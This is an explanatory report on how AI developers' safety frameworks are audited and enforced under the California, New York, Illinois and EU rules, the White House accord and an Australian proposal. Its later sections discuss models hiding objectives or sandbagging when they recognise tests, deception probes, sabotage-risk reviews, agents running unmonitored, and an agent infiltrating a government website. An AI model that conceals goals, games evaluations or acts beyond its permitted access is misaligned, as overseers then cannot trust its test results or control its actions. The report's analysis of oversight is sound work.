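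Developers can't let people make a weapon to test whether a model would help them, so testers ask the model expert questions or compare how well people do related but harmless tasks with and without its help. If the model does badly on all of these tests, the developer can reasonably conclude that it is below the threshold. If it does well, testers investigate further, or the developer assumes that the model has reached the threshold and adds the safeguards.

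For models at the High level, OpenAI commits to having safeguards before release, such as filters that block dangerous requests and security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. For models at the Critical level, it commits to safeguards during development too, because such a model could do harm before any customer uses it. An internal advisory group reviews the tests and safeguards and makes a recommendation. Senior managers, who are also responsible for the income a release would bring in, can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process.

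California has turned this practice into a legal list. Under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large frontier developer must describe its approach to ten matters:

- following national, international and industry standards
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing models against them
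- applying safeguards based on those assessments
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering
- identifying and responding to serious incidents
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out
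- managing risks from its own use of its models, including a model that evades oversight

New York and Illinois use almost the same list. New York's wording is slightly stricter, because the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each item. But no state sets a threshold or prescribes a safeguard. A developer could define its thresholds so that hardly any model would reach them, and still cover every item on the list.

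A developer also has some choice over which document legally binds it. In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance framework for California's law, separate from its older, voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework on the day the Illinois House passed its audit law, and designed it to meet all three states' requirements, as Mondaq reports. If an auditor holds a company only to the legal document, a stricter promise in another policy may go unchecked. But all three states prohibit a developer from making materially false or misleading statements anywhere about how it manages catastrophic risk.

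### Who is covered, and by which duties

The three state laws apply to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The framework duties apply only to developers of such models whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year. According to Mondaq, only a handful of models exceeded the computing threshold in July 2026, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

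The frameworks must address "catastrophic risk". The states define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, certain serious acts by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. A developer could therefore handle fraud or smaller cyberattacks badly without violating the framework the law requires.

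The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and places extra duties on the model's developer.

| | Must the developer publish a framework? | Must it follow the framework? | Who may demand evidence? | Who audits compliance? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A summary, under the voluntary code, where this helps to assess or reduce risk | Under the code, but the Act has no separate duty | The European Commission | The Commission or experts it appoints, if it chooses to | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
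| California, since January 2026 | Yes | Yes | No specific power in the Act | Nobody | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | Yes | Yes | A new state office can add reporting duties | Nobody | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, from January 2028 | Yes | Yes | The auditor | An outside firm that the developer hires every year | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
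| White House accord | No | No framework duty, only a voluntary promise of internal controls | Nobody | An external auditor, as a voluntary commitment | None |
| Australia (proposed) | Yes | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | "Significant", amount undecided |

Of the laws already passed, only those of the European Union and Illinois provide for someone outside the company to verify what it does. California and New York require publication and make it illegal for a developer to break its framework, but their laws include no routine check that the framework is followed. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) instead groups parts of the EU Act with the California and New York laws as disclosure rules, and describes Illinois as adding independent verification. This fairly describes what companies must routinely produce, but since August 2026 the European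 Commission has been able to demand much more.

### If a developer breaks its own framework

Suppose a developer promises to finish testing a new model for biological weapons risks before its staff use it extensively. Staff start using it extensively on 3 March, but the testers don't finish until 24 March. The developer has broken its own written procedure, like the ammonia plant that assessed its pump a week late.

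In California, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. Breaking the framework is a violation even if the tests find nothing wrong, and the attorney general can sue for a penalty. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a client alert, omits this penalty, though it lists those for failing to publish documents, making false statements and failing to report incidents.

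The attorney general would first have to learn about the late tests. The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months. When it releases the model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Either summary could be accurate and still leave out the two dates. The developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but late testing that harms nobody doesn't count as one.

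An employee is a more likely source. California protects staff who report a violation to the attorney general, but only if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A tester would probably qualify, but a software engineer who merely noticed people using the model would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower protections. The developer must give the protected staff an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with its directors every quarter.

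The Act does not give any official the right to inspect the company's records or test its models. The attorney general can use general powers to subpoena records, but would need a reason to start investigating.

The law also prohibits materially false statements about compliance, so the developer might have committed a second violation if it had publicly claimed to follow its framework. A statement that was reasonable and made in good faith is exempt. The exemption covers only the statement, so an honest mistake about the testing schedule would not excuse the late tests.

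The penalty is small for companies of this size. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the minimum for the law to apply, takes in about $29 million in three weeks. If waiting for the tests would have cost it a twentieth of that, about $1.4 million, it would have saved money by breaking the framework and paying the maximum fine for one violation. The chance of escaping detection adds to the incentive. Bad publicity, lawsuits and resignations may deter a developer more than the fine does.

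A developer can also change the promise, but it must publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. The invented developer could therefore decide that testing within a month of first use is enough, and the law would only require it to publish and explain the change.

### New York's new office

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law omits the third-party audit requirement and whistleblower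 protections that were in earlier drafts.

New York has a regulator with some room to add requirements. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services the job of implementing the law and the power to write regulations. The office may consider further reporting or publication duties, and could require developers to send it their frameworks. The Act does not mention inspections or audits, and a developer would probably challenge a regulation that introduced them. But the office could require each developer to report the dates on which it finished its tests and staff first used the model. This would make it much harder to hide tests that were finished after staff began using the model.

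Large developers must register with the office, keep their ownership details and contacts up to date, and pay a share of its costs. The office does not have to approve a company's safety measures first, so registration is not a licence. A developer that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the department has set quarterly deadlines for the summaries of risks from internal use.

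A second state body, the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, will review the frameworks that companies submit and independently evaluate AI systems, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Its review could assess whether the frameworks are adequate, but checking whether companies comply with them would require evidence from inside the companies.

### The audit in Illinois

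Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois uses the same template as the other two states and adds an audit requirement. Large developers must file a disclosure statement from January 2027, and must publish and follow a framework and hire an auditor from January 2028. A company that later becomes a large developer has 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

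The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* makes the audit a compliance review. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's requirements on frameworks, reports and public statements, describe any material deviation and the reason for it, and recommend ways to improve compliance. The Act does not require the auditor to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, although Mondaq describes the audits as examining model risks and mitigations. The closest requirement is a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority.

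At the invented developer, an auditor could compare the testing records with the log of who used the model and find the three-week gap. The Act entitles the auditor to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. However, the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions are reasonable, since a leak could help somebody steal or misuse a model. But an auditor who can't keep notes will struggle to support a finding that the developer disputes, and nobody will be able to recheck the work later.

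The Act deals with some conflicts of interest. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the auditor's fee depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor, pays it, and decides whether to hire it again next year. Factories in Gujarat had the same control over their auditors under the old system, with poor results. Illinois does not require auditors to be certified or their audits to be rechecked. It requires auditors to have experience and competence, but does not specify who decides whether they do.

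The developer has much to lose from an honest audit report. A developer that breaks its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one, and a "material deviation" reported by the auditor would be useful evidence for the attorney general.

The report goes to the developer first. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Those officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act lets the developer keep its redactions. Another clause exempts unredacted reports held by officials from public records requests, so legislators may have expected officials to obtain them somehow. A developer can redact only for listed reasons, such as trade secrets and security, and must describe what kind of information it removed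 and why.

The audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for financial statements, but the Act doesn't say which standards would apply to an AI safety framework. Until somebody writes suitable standards, two audit firms could do very different amounts of work and both claim to have met the requirement.

Federal law could eventually replace parts of these state laws. California lets its emergency office accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on reporting incidents. Illinois lets developers follow a federal rule instead of its Act only if that rule also requires independent audits at least as strict as the Act's. Several bills in Congress would require audits, but none had passed by late November 2026, according to a summary of a survey by Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie.

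### California's proposals for private checkers

California legislators have also considered bills to organise private checking. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, but a certified developer would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm from its models. Another bill, AB 1405, would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

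Neither bill became law in 2025, and Mondaq's July 2026 comparison of the three states lists no audit requirement in California. A register of auditors would make it easier to find out who an auditor is and whether anyone has complained, but it would not stop a developer from choosing the most lenient firm on the list. SB 813 would have given developers a stronger reason to seek certification, but also a reason to seek it from the least demanding body. Much would have depended on how readily the attorney general withdrew a body's designation.

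### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The commitment to have a safety framework comes from a voluntary code of practice, not the Act itself. Independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025.

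Developers that sign the code's chapter on safety and security agree to write a framework and give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy. They also send the office a report on each model's risks and safeguards. They must carry out their own adequacy and compliance reviews at least once a year. In many cases, the code also calls for independent evaluators to test a model.

Signing the code makes it easier for a developer to show that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance in some other way. Unlike in California, breaking a framework isn't an offence in itself under the Act. For the invented developer, the Commission would have to show that the late tests breached the Act's duty to assess and reduce risks.

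The Commission is much better placed to find out about them, though. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents and information from any developer the Act covers. If these are not enough to establish whether the developer complies, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model and its source code. It can fine a developer that refuses. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model.

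The fines are also much larger. A developer with $20 billion in worldwide turnover could owe up to $600 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. But the Commission does not have to use these powers, and the Act sets no audit schedule. Illinois requires an audit every year but gives its officials no power to test a model.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on advanced AI. National Law Review describes its four layers:

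1. The company runs internal controls on what its models can do and how they behave.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the auditors' reports and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

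On paper, the third layer is more ambitious than the Illinois audit because it covers whether the controls work, not just whether the company follows its framework. But the accord is voluntary, and it doesn't set qualifications for auditors, define independence, require anyone to publish a report or give a government agency the job of checking. It suggests that turning the steps into law "may make sense" over time.

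The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the accord may have some legal force anyway, because the promises are public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and has often done so when companies broke their privacy policies. It might also act against an AI developer that promised an external audit and never arranged one.

To prove deception, the FTC must normally show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It could easily prove that a company had no auditor, though the company could argue that its customers had never heard of the accord. Proving that a company's controls were not "robust" would be much harder, since the accord does not define the word. For a first deception, the FTC usually obtains an order to stop, without a fine. It can seek penalties if the company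 then breaks the order. This threat therefore works best against a company that makes precise promises and has already broken one.

Cato likes that companies can choose auditors who don't have a government licence, because this avoids the problems of government-run licensing. It doesn't discuss the conflict of interest this creates, but it identifies other gaps. A new developer that hasn't signed has promised nothing, and nobody knows whether a good audit report would protect a company from legal action. The accord also doesn't limit what the government may do to a company that breaks its commitments, and Cato fears that officials could use measures such as export controls with little justification.

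### Australia's proposed regulator

Australia plans to have a dedicated regulator enforce safety duties on developers of the most advanced AI models. Under the plan, which the government announced on 10 November 2026, these developers would have to publish and maintain safety frameworks, manage serious risks, keep their systems secure, allow independent evaluation of their models, report incidents quickly and adapt to new standards. The Australian AI Safety Institute would give the regulator technical help, as described in Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

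On the same day, the government released the recommendations of a review into how an OpenAI agent had infiltrated an Australian government health website. The government accepted all 18 recommendations and called the incident unacceptable and OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. Prompt reporting will likely be central to the new law.

The government has not published a bill or a starting date. It has yet to define a frontier company, a serious risk or a reportable incident, or to set the penalties. The most important open question for verification is what "independent evaluation" means. An evaluator who tests a finished model can learn what it can do, but won't discover that the developer tested it three weeks late. The regulator would need access to the company's records to find that out.

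A parliamentary committee also recommended limiting how officials could use what a company voluntarily discloses about an incident. The announcement didn't mention these limits, but the government has agreed to explore similar protections. As with confidential reports in aviation, the threat of punishment could discourage disclosure. But if the protection is too broad, a company could escape a penalty by reporting its own violation first.

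### Enforcement up to December 2026

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have publicly penalised an AI developer for breaking its own safety framework. There also appear to be no published information requests or fines under the Commission's new powers over these models, and no official draft of an auditing standard for Illinois. Authorities don't always announce investigations, so some could be under way.

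Most of the rules are also new. California's law had been in force for 11 months and the Commission's powers for four. New York was still preparing. Its office had opened registration, and on 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

The lack of cases is weak evidence of whether developers have kept their promises. In California, officials depend mostly on what companies and their staff report. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on critical safety incidents, and the attorney general must publish one on what employees have disclosed. Both reports will combine and anonymise the information, so readers may learn that a serious incident occurred but not which developer had it.

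## Can an auditor tell whether an AI developer follows its framework?

An auditor can check whether a developer tests its models every three months, as promised, by looking at the dates of the tests. If the developer promises "appropriate" security, the auditor first has to decide what that means. AI safety frameworks contain both kinds of promise, and developers can rewrite the frameworks at any time. An auditor therefore has to settle what the framework required on a given date before looking for evidence that the developer complied.

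### Three ways to judge compliance

Homewood and colleagues describe three methods for checking a developer against its own framework.

The simplest method is to judge each commitment as written. A developer might promise to seek internal and external feedback on a report about a model's capabilities. The reviewer looks for the feedback and records a pass, a fail or partial compliance. This takes little work, and outsiders can match every verdict to a sentence in the framework. But the commitment doesn't specify how much feedback is enough. If the developer sent the report to one sympathetic professor, some reviewers would record a pass and others wouldn't.

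A reviewer can instead test controls, which are policies, processes or technical measures that change a risk. The company, or a firm it hires, works out what has to be true for a commitment to hold, then lists controls that should make it true. In Homewood and colleagues' example, the aim is to keep a model's safety case accurate after release. There are five controls:

- two named people monitor the safety case
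- on-call engineers have a procedure for escalating incidents
- product managers have a system for sorting feedback from users
- staff review the possible threats every quarter
- staff meet to check the safety case after each release

The reviewer tests a random selection of the company's controls and marks each one yes or no. Two reviewers would usually agree on whether a meeting took place. But, as with OSHA's old checklist, a company could hold every meeting and still have an inaccurate safety case. The company also has a reason to choose controls that are easy to pass.

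Reviewers can also rate how mature each process is, on a scale from 1 to 5. For a promise to forecast when models will reach dangerous thresholds, a company that does little or no forecasting is at level 1. At level 2, it has described its process and repeats it regularly. At level 3, it follows a full written process consistently, and managers use the forecasts in their decisions. At level 4, it also measures how accurate its forecasts were, and at level 5, they are as accurate as those of the best human forecasters. The company complies if it reaches the target it chose beforehand, often level 3. Like the aviation scale from Present to Effective, this method gives credit for partial success, but it takes a lot of work to set up.

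Homewood and colleagues suggest judging the text as written for a minimal review, and they suggest controls for more ambitious ones. None of their suggested approaches uses maturity ratings.

### An example: OpenAI's Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, it classified Astra as its first model at that level, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations.

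One commitment in OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework applies to such a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes it as a promise to "halt further development" at Critical thresholds. The framework also requires safeguards during development at this level, so the halt presumably lasts until they are ready. An auditor would first have to confirm that this version was in force and that it was the right document, since OpenAI has a separate framework for the state laws.

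The auditor would then have to define "halt" and "development". The halt could start from the testers' first worrying result, the announcement of 7 August, or the formal decision 25 days later. "Development" could cover all work on the model or only work that makes it more capable. A ban on all work would make little sense, because OpenAI can hardly build safeguards for Astra without running it.

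With those definitions settled, the criteria might look like this:

| Criterion | Evidence an auditor would need | What is public | What only insiders could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI assessed Astra against the threshold before continuing development | Dated test results, internal Capabilities Report | The announcements of 7 August and 1 September | When testers first saw results near the threshold |
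| OpenAI halted development when Astra reached the threshold | Logs of training jobs, orders to stop work, list of exceptions | OpenAI's statement that it had paused some internal work | Which work stopped, which continued, and who approved it |
| OpenAI had safeguards for the Critical level before work resumed | Internal Safeguards Report, test results, access records | OpenAI's statement that it would restrict the full cyber capabilities | How well the safeguards held up in tests |
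| The advisory group reviewed both reports and made a recommendation | Minutes, the dated recommendation, interviews with members | The group's role, as the framework describes it | What the group recommended and what managers did about it |
| The board's safety committee could see how the process worked | Board papers and minutes | The committee's powers, as the framework describes them | What the committee saw, and when |

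An outsider can confirm when OpenAI made its announcements, but not that any work stopped. OpenAI's account may be accurate, but the evidence is in the company's logs and minutes.

Even with those records, the verdict could depend on the method. Suppose a developer said it could not rule out that a model had reached the Critical level, then continued the training run for six days. A reviewer judging the framework's text as written might call this a breach, or might find no breach because the developer had not yet concluded that the model was Critical. If the developer had a control requiring staff to suspend training within 24 hours of such a warning, the log would show that they had violated it. A reviewer rating maturity might find the company's process for stopping work sound and rate it well despite the delay.

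An apparent breach may also turn out to be allowed. Stelling and colleagues quote another line of OpenAI's framework, which lets the company's leadership "make decisions without the SAG's participation" (the SAG is OpenAI's advisory group). An auditor who found no recommendation from the group could report that it was missing but would struggle to call this a violation.

### Getting honest answers from staff

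An auditor can rarely tell from logs why a manager made an exception, so the auditor has to ask people. Homewood and colleagues write that employees might hold back because they fear retaliation, think that speaking up will change nothing, or believe that their confidentiality agreements forbid it. Employees may also all gain from staying quiet if a successful release would raise the company's value. Managers have a legal reason for caution too, because a written record that the company knew of a danger and did nothing could help somebody sue it for negligence.

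Homewood and colleagues suggest private interviews, anonymous surveys and clear advice to staff about what they may say. Interviews can work well because employees sometimes tell a reviewer things they haven't told senior managers. Reading employees' messages can backfire, because those who know about it may move sensitive discussions elsewhere.

Reviews also create security risks for the company. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In another case, an Amazon Web Services insider noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to access Capital One's banking data. A reviewer who learns how an AI developer protects its models could do similar damage.

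### How specific are the promises?

An auditor's job is much easier if the framework says exactly what the company will do. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the risk management organisation SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria taken from a model framework, which adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance, and each area has equal weight.

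Each criterion gets a score from 0 to 100 per cent. A framework that doesn't mention the subject gets 0, one that partly addresses it gets 25, and one that covers it well with minor gaps gets 75. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two more checked it for consistency.

Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A developer that copied its competitors' best passage on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so developers could improve a lot without inventing anything.

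Scores on audits varied widely. Stelling and colleagues gave these figures for eight of the developers:

| Developer | Overall | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 25% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 0% | 50% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 90% |
| Meta | 21% | 0% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 50% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% | 0% | 25% |

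Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic and Naver also scored 0 on internal audit. G42, an Emirati company, scored highest on external audit because it promised a yearly outside check of whether it follows its framework. Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". OpenAI promised outside checks of its security and safeguards, but not of whether it follows the framework as a whole. No developer promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

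Some individual promises are easy to check. Amazon named the encryption standards it uses, so an auditor could find it in breach by inspecting one server. Naver promised to evaluate its models every three months, or sooner if performance increased sixfold. By contrast, xAI said only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", and it is hard to imagine what evidence would prove that false.

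These scores measure what the frameworks contain, not what companies do, so a developer with good habits and a short document scores badly. The researchers also didn't judge whether a promised process was any good. They intended the benchmark to be demanding, and SaferAI had an interest in one of the results because it had helped G42 write its framework. The scores also apply to old documents. For example, Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

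### Changes that developers don't point out

When a framework changes, the auditor needs to know which promises changed and when. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much of this a reader could learn from the developer's own account of a revision, such as a changelog or blog post.

Zhu divided the frameworks into individual commitments and compared each version with the next. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firm the duty is, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a test result. Zhu then asked whether someone reading only the developer's account would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

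For eight pairs of versions, the developer had published an account. These contained 392 material changes:

| What the account told readers | Changes | Counted as silent under the strict standard? | Under the lenient standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change and its direction | 140 | No | No |
| The commitment or general subject, but not the direction or substance | 134 | Yes | No |
| Nothing that identified the change | 118 | Yes | Yes |

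The share of silent changes was 64 per cent (252 of 392) under the strict standard and 30 per cent (118 of 392) under the lenient one.

Google DeepMind, for example, changed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The old version referred to "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" of progress. The new version said "historical rates" and dropped the 2x figure. The company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. An auditor could have checked progress against the 2x figure but must now decide what "substantially" means.

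Zhu also examined whether commitments became stronger or weaker across 12 pairs of versions, including four from xAI, which published no account of its revisions. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75 per cent weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Under the strict standard, developers did not disclose 70 per cent of the weakenings, compared with 52 per cent of the strengthenings.

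The 75 per cent figure leaves out 173 commitments that were completely new. If these count as changes, fewer than half of all the changes weakened a framework. Zhu's method also doesn't weigh commitments by importance, though some of the new ones may matter more than the ones they replaced, and some less.

The exact percentages are uncertain for other reasons. Zhu worked alone, designed the coding rules and settled the disputed cases. Much of the coding was done by Claude models, which are made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. The reliability checks relied on Claude too. In one check, two other Claude models agreed only weakly with Zhu on which changes a company had fully announced. They scored about 0.6 on a scale where 0.667 is the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. They agreed much better on which changes were material. Splitting the text into small units also raises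 the rate. When Zhu counted whole sections instead, the strict figure fell to 49 per cent and the lenient one to 20 per cent. Eight pairs of versions are too few to show which kind of account informs readers best.

The percentages are less certain than the practical lesson, which is that auditors should compare the full texts themselves. An auditor who reads only the current version will take every earlier weakening as the baseline. Developers could make the comparison much easier by publishing a marked-up copy of each revision. Anthropic has done so for most of its recent revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest revision. Zhu counted 86 material changes in that version, 58 of them silent under the strict standard.

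California's law requires a developer to justify a material change to its framework, but not to list every commitment the change affects. Zhu proposes requiring such a list, showing whether each commitment was strengthened or weakened. An auditor would find this far more useful than a general explanation.

### Known lapses and an alleged breach

Much of what the public knows about broken promises comes from the developers themselves. Anthropic (2026) lists four shortfalls that the company found when it reviewed the first year of its policy, in October 2024:

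- It finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline.
- It changed the tasks in a test of how well models work on their own, without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step.
- Tests in one area were not explicitly designed to provide the safety margin in the policy.

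Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The late tests would have been the easiest to prove. But an auditor who checked only dates would have missed the weak testing techniques, which probably mattered most because a model can look safe when nobody has tested it properly.

The company responded to three of the four shortfalls partly by changing the policy. For example, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were worse. That may have been sensible, but it also meant that the same delay would no longer count as a shortfall, much as an employer can avoid a citation by promising less frequent maintenance.

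The company went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 removed its promise to pause development unilaterally in some circumstances. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by the person who led the rewrite, says that some of the old requirements were "distorting our safety efforts". Openly removing a promise is not a breach, however important the promise was, so a reviewer checking compliance would have nothing to report. A reviewer assessing adequacy could ask whether the company had become less safe.

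xAI has faced a direct allegation. Stelling and colleagues say that it released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, despite a promise in its framework to share such results. They report no reply from xAI. Anyone could check this promise from outside, because it was a promise to publish something. But the final version of the framework came out only in August 2025, so xAI could have argued that it was not yet bound by the earlier draft. The draft also contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version dropped. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests were above the thresholds in the draft.

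### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues that the danger from its current models is low. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of these reports.

The first review covered a 2025 pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage people's work. METR (2025) read the full and redacted drafts and got more evidence from Anthropic in writing and in conversation. Both organisations revised their documents as a result. METR agreed that the risk was very low and found the redactions justified on balance.

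In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to the unredacted text. A second version of the review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, but that some parts needed more analysis.

METR was more critical in May. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development, based partly on an internal survey about how people used the models. METR (2026) found that the survey's sample was too small, its questions too coarse and its framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that the argument left out the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before it could do all of it.

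METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic then planned changes to the report. METR took these into account in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) but still found the conclusion inadequately supported.

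This result is more useful than a pass or a fail because it separates whether a claim is true from whether the company has shown it to be true. A developer that reaches the right answer with poor evidence may get the next one wrong. But none of these reviews checked compliance. METR tested Anthropic's arguments, not whether staff had followed the policy. Homewood and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic and G42 had committed to outside compliance reviews, but neither company appears to have published one.

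The current arrangements also leave room to skip reviews of the risk reports. In a copy of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* from August 2026, the company only "aims" to have them reviewed. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, has been able to request a review and must approve the reviewer. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, says the trust did not request a review of the August 2026 report.

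Anthropic disclosed several problems in that 186-page report. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that the programs Anthropic uses to screen for dangerous content, called classifiers, had a gap that lasted 11 months before the company noticed. Thezvi's commentary also mentions AI agents that had run unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting these problems, but readers can't tell how many others it missed, which is the main thing an outside auditor could help to establish.

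### What tests of a model can't show

Even an auditor with full access can't verify some claims from a model's behaviour. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that governments increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and will not escape control. Developers mostly respond with behavioural tests, which give the model tasks and study its responses. But a model that conceals an objective throughout the tests would produce the same responses as a model without one.

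A clean result from behavioural tests is evidence that a model has no hidden objective only if the tests could have exposed one. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective. If the tests would expose such a model half the time, then by the formula for clean audit reports, a clean result lowers the chance to about 5 per cent. If such a model would behave well throughout the tests, the chance stays at 10 per cent.

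Developers can defend their tests by arguing that their models are bad at hiding what they do. According to thezvi, Anthropic argues in its August 2026 report that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and much of the rest of its case depends on this. Its evidence is that the models did badly when testers asked them to reason or act without revealing it. Thezvi finds the conclusion plausible but points out that this evidence also comes from tests, and a model that recognised them as tests might hide its abilities.

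Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests work well for narrower claims. If a model gives correct instructions for a cyberattack, it can help with one. Showing that a model lacks an ability is harder, because the testers may not have tried hard enough, as Anthropic acknowledged in its 2024 review.

For hidden objectives, they want evidence from inside the model. One method uses a probe, a simple program that looks for patterns in a model's internal activity. In one experiment they cite, probes caught between 95 and 99 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. If deception were rare, many flags would still be false alarms. For example, if one response in 1,000 were deceptive and a probe caught 95 per cent of those, only about 9 per cent of the responses it flagged would be deceptive.

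The paper proposes a trial in which an independent verifier repeats a developer's probe results, disables parts of the model to see whether its behaviour changes, and compares the model before and after safety training. The verifier would publish the outcome even if it did not support the developer's results. Some of this is possible on smaller models, but the paper says the full method isn't yet practical on the largest ones. A developer could also train a model to produce reassuring probe results, so the verifier could still be misled.

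The argument is less damaging to compliance audits than the paper's title suggests. California's law requires a developer to follow its framework, but not to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. An auditor can check whether the developer ran the promised tests without vouching for every conclusion drawn from them. The paper also says that California dropped the civil penalties that were in an earlier bill, but the law does have penalties. The paper relies on secondary sources for most of the 21 laws and policies it surveys.

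Auditors need to word their reports carefully, because a reader could easily mistake a statement about test results for a claim about the model. An auditor can support the statement "The developer completed its planned tests for deception and found none," but "The model is not deceptive" goes well beyond the evidence.

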